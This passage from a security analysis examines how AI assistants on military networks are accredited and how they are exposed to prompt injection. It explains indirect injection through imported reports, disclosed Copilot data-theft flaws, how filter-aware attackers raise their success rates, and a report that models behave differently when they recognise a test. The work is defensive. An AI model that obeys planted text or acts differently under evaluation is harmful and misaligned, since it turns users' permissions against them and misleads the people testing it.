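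The criticism of snapshots is fair, especially for assistants, but continuous monitoring helps only if it measures the right things. A dashboard that shows every server has its latest patch may show nothing unusual when an assistant sends a file to a colleague who shouldn't have it, since sending files is one of the assistant's normal functions.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026, automates an earlier part of the process. Companies can submit code to the Army's software platform for security checks before they have a contract. Chiulli, by then the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to get a "green check mark" within minutes. David Wright, chief architect for the Army's Software and Innovation Center, said the aim was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to give vendors quick feedback on what they need to fix (Mitchell, 2026,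 *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

Code that passes the checks moves into a level 5 environment, from which the company can offer it to the Army. Chiulli is also seeking reciprocity with the other services. At first only companies with a Defense Department access card can use Gatekeeper, but the Army plans to admit others through Login.gov, the government's public sign-on service. Harper (2026) reported in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* that the Army would begin adding AI models to the checks in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's.

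Gatekeeper should find many ordinary flaws sooner, including the kind Chiulli listed in his memo on NGC2. It is less likely to find excess authority, because a code scanner looks for programming errors. If a vendor submits an assistant whose application can read a mailbox and send messages, the message tool may work as designed and contain no such errors.

The AI models in Gatekeeper also create a small privilege separation problem, because they will read code from companies the Army doesn't know. If a model's verdict alone could admit code to the level 5 environment, a dishonest company would have a reason to hide text in its code to influence that verdict. According to the Army, the models are meant to strengthen existing security tools and help decide what to fix first, which is a safer role. Chiulli also said the Army would be cautious about introducing them.

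### Rules written for AI

Assessors don't yet have a NIST list of controls made for assistants. NIST has been working on control overlays, each a complete set of controls that adapts its general catalogue to one type of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, covering assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers.

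By October 2026, NIST had published an outline only for the predictive AI overlay, which covers systems such as software that scores loan or job applications, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The overlays for assistants and agents were still proposals. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order of September 29 required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents.

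Agencies can limit an assistant without waiting for the overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the existing catalogue as a common foundation for managing risk to AI systems, with methods similar to those for any software. The catalogue's controls on least privilege and separation of duties already apply. An overlay could add details that assessors now have to work out for themselves, such as whether to treat each tool as a separate permission and how to test an assistant that has read a hostile document.

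Congress also ordered new rules in two AI security sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI systems, and required a report by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes a security framework for the department's AI technologies that weighs costs against benefits. The act also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department already uses, according to LawAI. A Lawfare analysis warned that the department might give safety less attention in this assessment than the law's wording suggests, but described cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon agreed.

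For the 2027 act, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The incident reports would be especially useful for accreditation because an authorizing official at one command could learn that an assistant had misused a tool at another.

The Department of War's most concrete new rules concern software that AI helps to write. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on September 8. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). A human must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.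 For each AI-enabled capability, the department's components must also assess the risks of the particular use, check performance before deployment, and keep monitoring it in operation.

### Why approval of the host is weak evidence about the assistant

The case against relying on accreditation for assistants has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An authorization covers a described system with a known boundary and known functions.
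2. An assistant's behaviour depends on its context, its tools and its model version.
3. Users and vendors change all three after the approval.
4. An authorization for the hosting environment is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant will do with its permissions.

The premise about boundaries is true, but it doesn't determine where the boundary lies. If the headquarters relies on the cloud service's approval alone, the official has reviewed the computers and very little of the assistant. If it draws the boundary around the application and all six tools, the official can see that the assistant is able to read imported reports and order fuel. The Air Force took a step in this direction by keeping its NIPRGPT chatbot from reaching outside systems. Even a full description of the assistant can list "sends messages to colleagues" as a function without establishing which messages it will send.

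Ordinary programs, like assistants, depend on their inputs and versions. A payroll program will pay the wrong person if a staff record is false. But programmers wrote every step the payroll program can take, and an assessor can read those steps. Nobody can read a model's weights and list the tool calls it might request. The surrounding software still limits what those requests can do. An assistant without a message tool can't send a message, whatever is in its context. An assistant's behaviour therefore depends on its inputs and version only within a limit that engineers can set and assessors can test.

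The claim that all three things change after approval is true to different degrees:

| What changes | Who changes it | When | What can catch a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor supplies it and the customer may control its installation | At each update | Tests before installation |
| Tools | Vendors, the agency's developers, or staff who build their own agents | When someone adds a feature or connection | Review of each new tool |
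| Context | The user and everyone whose text the assistant reads | At every request | Rules that software applies to every tool call |

The premise is weakest for model versions on closed networks, where the customer can test each update before installing it, as the department did with Claude. Such tests can catch a general decline in quality but may miss a narrower change, because two versions can have the same average score and fail on different tasks.

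Tools change more easily. Vincent reported that the department announced ChatGPT Mil with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, and with "additional features sequenced over time". Garciga told Breaking Defense that companies such as Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each adding generative AI in their own way to software the Army had fielded years ago. The Army was renegotiating its service agreements to keep its data secure, but he expected to "miss some things". Army Cyber Command also plans to expand its agents' permissions.

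Defenders of accreditation can answer that a good programme already deals with change by testing new versions, reviewing new tools and monitoring the system in use. This answer is strong for tools, because a reviewer doesn't need to start again each time. If an assistant has *r* reading tools and *a* acting tools, a new acting tool adds *r* routes from reading to acting, and a new reading tool adds *a* routes. If the headquarters added a seventh tool, one that could change stock records, it would add three routes, one from each reading tool, and an official could examine all three in a morning.

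Reviewing every agent that staff create would be much harder. At one hour each, 200,000 agents would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. But most of them are probably saved instructions with no new permissions, so a department could manage the work if the rules required a review only when an agent gains a tool or access to new data.

Monitoring is less effective when the assistant can act quickly. If an agent makes one tool call every three seconds and the security team needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent may have sent 100 messages by then, and nobody can take back the ones that recipients have read. Automatic quarantine, as in the NGC2 test, shortens the delay, but it still depends on behaviour that looks unusual, and a single supply request to the wrong depot looks like any other. The delay matters much less for drafts and searches, because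 an officer can discard a bad result.

None of these measures covers what enters the assistant's context. A reviewer can't approve next month's partner reports in advance, but the assistant will read them under the permissions the official approved today. The conclusion therefore holds when the official approves the hosting environment, and partly holds even when the official approves the whole assistant with careful change control.

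An official can, however, approve limits that don't depend on the context. The owner of the headquarters assistant could state in the ATO application that the software blocks every supply request once an imported report has entered the conversation. An assessor can test that rule by loading a report and trying to place an order, much as they would test whether a user without clearance can open a secret file. The rule would also apply to new model versions and future reports. The headquarters would need a new decision to remove the rule, and it probably would want to remove it at some point, because the rule also stops an officer from ordering extra fuel after a genuine report of a damaged pipeline.

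## Prompt injection across tool boundaries

The main reason to block supply requests after an assistant has read an imported report is prompt injection, in which a model treats text as instructions even though the source has no authority to give them.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instructions to the assistant. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners gives a hypothetical example with an agent that installs security patches and can change almost any file. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a routine patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the insider's permissions, so the boundary between ordinary staff and the IT group fails.

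In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the assistant but writes something that the assistant later reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV, the model treats it as an order to approve the application, and the candidate gets an interview. The company loses control of a hiring decision even though no data leaves its systems.

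People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", treats them as separate problems and finds that developers who mix them up tend to ignore injection because they think a model's embarrassing answers are the vendor's concern. Unlike a jailbreak, which mostly breaks the vendor's rules, an injection uses the customer's own tools and data against the customer.

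In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model is already biased or unreliable when the customer receives it. A prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged and normally ends when the injected text leaves the context, but it can last longer if the assistant saves the text as a memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let outside text into saved memories and then exposed the user's later conversations to an outside server.

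Prompt injection most closely resembles ordinary code injection, in which a program also runs an attacker's data as if it were a command. But programmers usually know how to prevent code injection.

### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The application joins everything in the context into a single sequence of tokens. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

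P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This expression does not record who wrote each token. If the officer wrote x₅₀ and a foreign journalist wrote x₅₀₀, both are just earlier tokens. Developers can put markers around the journalist's text, and vendors can train a model to give the operator's instructions more weight. These measures make some injections fail, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they change the probabilities without making any output impossible.

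A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer but much less useful. Officers will want an assistant to follow the steps in a supply manual or do what a colleague's email requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents also have to follow tool descriptions and add-ons they encounter partway through a task. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads a script from elsewhere, but a browser usually has the script's address and can restrict what it does. An agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from.

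### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that use the command language SQL. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

The remedy is a parameterised query, which works in three steps:

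1. The programmer writes the command with a blank where the surname will go.
2. The database reads the command and fixes its structure.
3. The database puts the surname into the blank as a value, whatever characters it contains.

In a parameterised query, the database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the visitor's input as a value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command. A developer can write a similar-looking prompt with a blank for the document. But the model receives the filled-in prompt as one sequence and does not fix the structure of the task before it processes the document, so the document can affect everything that follows.

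David C says that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equally complete fix. He thinks there is a good chance that there will never be one. He also fears that history will repeat itself. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL. Safer methods became normal only after years of breaches. Website owners had a complete fix to adopt, but owners of AI assistants may have to limit the damage indefinitely.

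His test is for a system's owner to imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. The headquarters would have to ask whether it could tolerate whoever wrote a partner report sending messages and ordering fuel. The test overstates the likelihood of harm, since many injections fail, but it is a sensible way to find the worst case. He suggests that if the owner can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

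### The confused deputy

David C prefers to classify prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. To collect usage statistics, Tymshare let the compiler write files in the system directory where it was stored, which also held the company's billing file.

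Tymshare's customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in that directory and let it overwrite the file. The system had failed to keep customers out of the company's accounts, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The basic fault was that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company and had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

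Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer with no right to change the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

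At the headquarters, the assistant is in the compiler's position, and whoever wrote an imported report is in the customer's. The report's writer can't order fuel, but the assistant can, because it works with the logistics officer's permissions. The depot's software checks those permissions, just as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, so it advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

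The assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler in two ways. Tymshare's customer could choose only where the debugging output went, whereas the report's author may influence which tool the model calls and what it puts in every field. The compiler also kept the customer's file name separate from its own code, so its designers could attach the right authority to that name. A model mixes everything in its input, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

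Capabilities still help with choices the officer makes beforehand, such as who receives a message, though a report may affect its wording.

### From an imported report to a fuel order

Suppose a hostile author plants text in a report that a partner passes on in good faith. An officer asks the assistant about fuel stocks, and the search tool returns the report among its results. The text crosses four boundaries before it can affect the depot:

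| Boundary | What software checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's network to the headquarters' store | Whether the file is in a permitted format and free of malicious code | The report passes |
| Store to context | Whether the officer may read the report | The officer may |
| Context to tool call | Nothing, unless the assistant tracks labels | The report can influence the call |
| Tool call to depot | Whether the officer may order fuel | The officer may |

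Every check works as designed, but none establishes whether the officer wanted this order. The officer does not have to open the report for the attack to work. The report can stay in the store for months until someone asks a question that matches it.

The number of exposed routes depends on whom the headquarters counts as an outsider. If outside text arrives only through imported reports, it can reach two of the six routes from reading to acting. Counting mail from partners as outside text brings the total to four. Over time, staff will almost certainly also save outside documents in the shared files, which would expose all six.

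### Rules of thumb

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises users who combine tools themselves never to combine all three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his condition. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

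- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or another reliable check to be in place. The important difference from Willison's condition is that C covers changing records as well as sending data out.

The two rules give different answers at the headquarters. In the comparison below, the application opens only the tools that each task needs, and the ordering system counts as sensitive:

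| Task | Willison's conditions met | Meta's properties present | Meta's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an imported report | Untrusted content | A | No approval needed |
| Order the parts on a schedule in the shared files | Private data | B and C | No approval needed |
| Order extra fuel because of an imported report | Untrusted content | A, B and C | Approval needed |
| Answer a partner's email using the shared files | All three | A, B and C | Approval needed |

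The fuel order meets only one of Willison's conditions, because no private data leaves the network. He wrote them about data theft, so a headquarters that used them as its only test would let a stranger's report trigger the fuel order.

Meta's rule catches the fuel order, but it leaves fewer options on a secret network than in a company. Nearly every system there is sensitive, so most useful sessions have property B from the start. An assistant in such a session can either read outside text or take actions without approval, but not both. Separate sessions for reading and ordering would satisfy the rule, but an officer who pastes a summary from the reading session into the ordering session would bring the untrusted text with it.

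The rule also has a gap that matters more to a headquarters than to most companies. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent that can write only to trusted recipients counts as lacking property C. By that standard, an assistant could read a planted report and then message any cleared colleague without approval. If the message falsely warned that a bridge was closed, it could send a convoy the wrong way. The rule does not cover the less serious results of an injection, and Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answers among them. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that users may approve a request without reading it.

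David C favours a simpler rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This closely resembles Biba's low-water mark policy. It also gives a clear answer at the headquarters, where a partner's staff may write to the logistics office but may not order fuel. An assistant that has read their report could therefore only send the office a message.

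### Disclosed flaws in commercial assistants

Researchers have found injection flaws in many products. By June 2025 Willison could list cases in assistants from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic, among others. Three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot are the most relevant to a headquarters, because Copilot works across an organisation's mail, chats and files with the user's permissions:

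| Flaw | Boundary crossed | Data exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | From an outsider's email to the user's private data, and from there to an outside server | Information in Copilot's context, including earlier chats | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | From an outsider's link to the user's stored data, and from there to the outsider | Emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, one-time login codes | By mid-June 2026 |
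| ReLeak (three flaws) | From an outsider's email to the user's mailbox, and from there to an outside server | Confidential email data | September 17, November 11 and November 15, 2026 |

The security firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Its researchers called it the first "zero-click" flaw in an AI product, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

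SearchLeak required the victim to click a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists the data at risk, and OffSeq's *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* (2026) notes that the theft looked like normal Copilot activity. Microsoft's official entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the flaw as command injection, which means that software fails to neutralise special elements in a command. That label may suit the ordinary software flaws that were also part of SearchLeak, but it suits prompt injection badly because a prompt has no fixed set of special elements to neutralise and any ordinary sentence might act as an instruction.

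In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) disclosed the three newest flaws on December 3 for the security company Cato Networks. Cato's researchers had reported them to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, and had no indication that anyone had used them in a real attack, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). One flaw let data out of a sandbox, an isolated area for running code, although Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. An official who relied on that documentation when approving Copilot would have been counting on a restriction that didn't work.

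Microsoft's fixes for ReLeak closed the three routes through which data could escape. Willison had observed in earlier cases that vendors usually respond this way. Such fixes are worth having because they stop the theft, but they leave the model as likely as before to treat an outsider's text as an instruction. It is therefore unsurprising that researchers found new escape routes in the same product about a year after EchoLeak. Researchers have good reason to concentrate on Copilot because it has access to so much data, so the discovery of three sets of flaws in it doesn't show that it is worse than its rivals.

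*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on agents and concludes that every one involved a failure to control where information could flow. At least six also involved excess privilege.

### What changes on a closed network

Each of the Copilot flaws ended with data reaching an outsider over the internet. On a network with no internet connection that last step should fail, which is a real advantage of an air gap. The supply of untrusted text shrinks much less:

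- Imported news and reports come from authors outside the government, and a hostile state can publish articles that it expects analysts to collect.
- Partner documents may include text that the partner's own staff copied from elsewhere and never examined.
- Mail on a secret network comes from cleared colleagues, but they forward attachments and paste in passages by other people.
- Insiders can write directly into shared files.

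Insiders who already have access to the network can use prompt injection to gain a colleague's permissions. A clerk who can't order fuel could leave a note in a shared folder that tells the logistics officer's assistant to order it. Everyone on the network has a clearance, but so did Manning, Snowden and Teixeira when they leaked classified documents, so a clearance doesn't guarantee that a person's text is safe to act on.

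The tools themselves are another source of injected instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An agency can control this source more easily than the others because it decides which tools to install.

Even if planted text is very rare, the headquarters is likely to import some eventually. If it imported 500 reports a day and one in 100,000 contained an injection, it would have an 84 percent chance of importing at least one in a year. Most injections would have no effect, either because no search returned them or because the model did not act on them.

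Theft and tampering have most of their steps in common. Let e be the chance that planted text enters the context, f the chance that the model follows it, x the chance that stolen data gets out, and a the chance that a harmful action goes through:

chance of theft = e × f × x

chance of tampering = e × f × a

If closing the network cuts x from 50 percent to 1 percent, theft becomes fifty times less likely, but tampering remains as likely as before. The fuel goes to the wrong depot whether or not the attacker receives a reply. Vendors have usually repaired these flaws by blocking a route out, which does not prevent tampering.

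Planted text can influence decisions even if the assistant has no tools for taking action. It could lead the assistant to leave a damaged bridge out of a summary, and a planner might then send a convoy that way. If the planner saves the summary in the shared files, later searches will return it as the headquarters' own work. In David C's example, a candidate similarly got an interview because a person acted on a false assessment.

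A closed network makes it harder for an outsider to refine an injection, because they can't see what happened to a report after it crossed the air gap and may not know which tools the assistant has. This matters because David C expects attackers to need several attempts to get an injection right. He recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal the early attempts. The outsider is at less of a disadvantage if the network runs a commercial model, because they can practise on the public version. The disadvantage hardly applies to an insider, who can use the same assistant as everyone else.

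None of these published cases shows a prompt injection on a classified network. The Copilot flaws affected a commercial service, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names no classified network among its eleven attacks. The argument that classified networks are at risk therefore rests on how the models work and what they read there. But the lack of a public case is only weak evidence of safety. Assistants are new to most of these networks, and a government would probably keep the details of an incident secret. The government might also fail to recognise an incident, because an order placed through an injection appears in the log under the officer's name. To tell such an order from an honest mistake, an investigator would need a copy of everything in the model's context when it placed the order.

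## How well trained models and filters resist injected instructions

Two defences against prompt injection leave an assistant's permissions unchanged. A vendor can train the model to ignore instructions from sources that have no authority over it, and a developer can add filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. These defences don't close any route from reading to acting, but they reduce both theft and tampering by lowering f, the chance that a model follows planted text once that text is in its context.

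### Training the model

Vendors train models to follow a ranking of sources, which they call an instruction hierarchy. The operator's standing instructions outrank the user's request, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. The vendor gives the model many tasks in which some text violates this ranking, and rewards the model for continuing with the user's task. The trained model can still make two kinds of error: obeying an injected instruction, or ignoring instructions in a document that the user wants followed.

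Such training needs many good attacks, and OpenAI now has a model write them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red by rewarding it when a defending model broke the ranking. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections, but keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. TechRepublic reported that one technique worked more than 95 percent of the time on the older GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

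OpenAI also built an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker can test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and receive a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

Developers who can't retrain a model often write a rule into its standing instructions. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models to require explicit approval for any dangerous action and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. One treated a bare request to go ahead as the approval. Jing put these requests to the models openly, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden text, but it shows how weak a written rule can be when no software enforces it.

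### Filters on the way in and out

An input filter is usually a classifier, a small model that reads each document or tool result and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. The application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. An output filter examines the assistant's reply or proposed tool call. Task Shield, an early system that Jing describes, checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. On AgentDojo, 2.07 percent of attacks succeeded against it, and the assistant completed 69.79 percent of its tasks.

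The filter's threshold is hard to set because injections are rare. At the rate assumed earlier, the headquarters receives about two injections a year. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the headquarters' 500 daily reports would raise about 1,800 false alarms a year. Staff would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them, or the developers would raise the threshold and let more injections through.

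Adding a filter to a trained model helps most against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. Suppose the filter misses 10 percent of injections and the model follows 2 percent of those it reads. If the two fail independently, 0.2 percent of injections succeed. But an attacker who has a copy of the filter can send only the injections it misses, which brings the success rate back up to 2 percent.

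### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Testers measure both defences by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Some vendors publish the opposite figure, the share of attempts that the model resisted. Either figure depends on who wrote the attacks and what the testers counted as a success. It also depends on how many tries the attacker had. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

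1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate of one try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

If injected instructions succeed 0.5 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 500 tries will probably succeed at least once. If the vendor cuts the rate tenfold, the attacker needs 5,000 tries for the same odds. A state that generates the texts automatically can make that many with little difficulty, though a person writing each one by hand would struggle to.

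Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the danger when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time in half of a test's scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 0.5 percent, from which the formula predicts that an attacker who tries 500 times in each scenario will succeed at least once in 92 percent of them. The attacker would actually succeed in only about half.

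Something similar probably happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, according to VentureBeat's report on the system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests. At that rate, at least one of 30 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6 percent, which suggests that the attack never worked in some scenarios.

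The formula underestimates the danger when attackers learn from their failures, because each try is then more likely to succeed than the last. Wording that works on one headquarters' assistant may also work at every other headquarters that uses the same model.

Single results also depend partly on chance. Jing ran the same cases repeatedly at a setting meant to minimise randomness, and the runs agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. A test that tries each attack once may therefore show a model resisting an attack that would succeed on the next run.

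### What the main tests have found

AgentDojo, a test introduced in 2024, gives an agent an ordinary job and plants an instruction in the output of one of its tools. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's instructions and the system messages count as trusted, and everything the tools return counts as untrusted. AgentDojo scores both how often the attack succeeds and how much of the user's work the agent completes, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. InjecAgent, another early test, has 1,054 cases covering 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools.

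Fixed tests like these make it easy to compare models, but vendors can train against them, and they become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two of its injection tests because recent models resist nearly every attack in them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, point out that trained models and filters often do well on fixed tests but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to these defenses.

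Participants in public red-teaming competitions compete to find new attacks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with the UK AI Security Institute, several leading AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan on a paper about one large competition against agents. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that inject instructions. A military buyer has reason to value this government involvement, since a vendor that tests its own model also chooses the attacks and decides which results to publish.

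Gray Swan reuses attacks from its competitions as a benchmark. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, at its release in June 2026, had the lowest attack success rate yet on one such benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results for 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on coding, computer use and other tools, with the model's safeguards switched on. The attacks were meant to cause outcomes such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

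| Test | Model | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect injections | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
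| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. They do show that resistance depends heavily on the setting. The same Claude model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's extra safeguards helped there, though more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 tries.

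GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's own automated test, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, but only about threefold on Gray Swan's test. If the tries were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to roughly 2.1 percent per try for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 percent for Astra, still less than a fourfold improvement. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, and the company also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Astra probably learned most about the kinds of attack it trained on, so the Gray Swan result is a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

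Even the Gray Swan figure may be optimistic. The attacks date from competitions in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI released Astra in September, so the participants could not adapt their attacks to it.

Another OpenAI test suggests that the improvement extends beyond resistance to GPT-Red. The company gave each model a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged it to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52 percent of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate for Sol is far higher than ordinary use would produce.

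Scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Government networks often adopt new models more slowly, as the long wait for ChatGPT Mil showed, so a vendor's latest card may describe a different model from the one a headquarters runs. The headquarters needs a score for its own version, with its own tools and filters in place.

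### What the tests leave out

The published tests mostly involve coding, browsing and office work. Military documents are full of genuine orders, so a planted order for fuel could look like the text around it. A model trained not to follow commands in documents might also fail to act on a genuine order.

Long tasks create more opportunities for an attack. An agent that reads 300 documents overnight may read several planted texts, or one instruction spread across many pages. Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long injections. Limiting the length of each passage could therefore help, but an assistant that reads whole reports gives an attacker room for a long injection.

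An insider, such as a clerk at the headquarters, knows things that a competitor in a public contest doesn't, including which depot usually sends the fuel, how the logistics officer words a request and which orders nobody questions. An injection that fits the routine is harder for the model, a filter or a colleague to recognise.

Many tests also exclude plain falsehoods. Jacob and colleagues define prompt injection as text that makes a model abandon its assigned task, so their definition excludes false information that the model uses while doing that task. An assistant can therefore resist every injected instruction and still pass on a false report.

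An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. If the assistant in a test has no tool for moving money, an instruction to move money can't succeed, and counting that failure as resistance overstates how well the model resists attacks. Jing cites a study of several leading models, which recommends that testers report whether the attacker's goal was achievable.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. A strange command in an otherwise tidy inbox is an obvious clue that the model is being tested. It is unclear how much this lowers measured attack rates, but buyers have a reason to test with real documents from their own files.

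### Ordinary users and patient adversaries

The falling rates are good news for ordinary use. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, described a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The assistant's standing instructions told it not to reveal secrets or run commands because of anything in an email, but Willison also credits the training AI companies now do. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.05 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

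Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. That advice is consistent with the result, because the challenge tested one assistant guarding one secret against attackers with limited time and money, while a foreign intelligence service could work on the same problem for years.

The number of tries explains much of the disagreement between people who find the new figures reassuring and people who don't. Suppose training cuts the chance that a model follows a planted text from 4 percent to 0.2 percent, and that the tries are independent:

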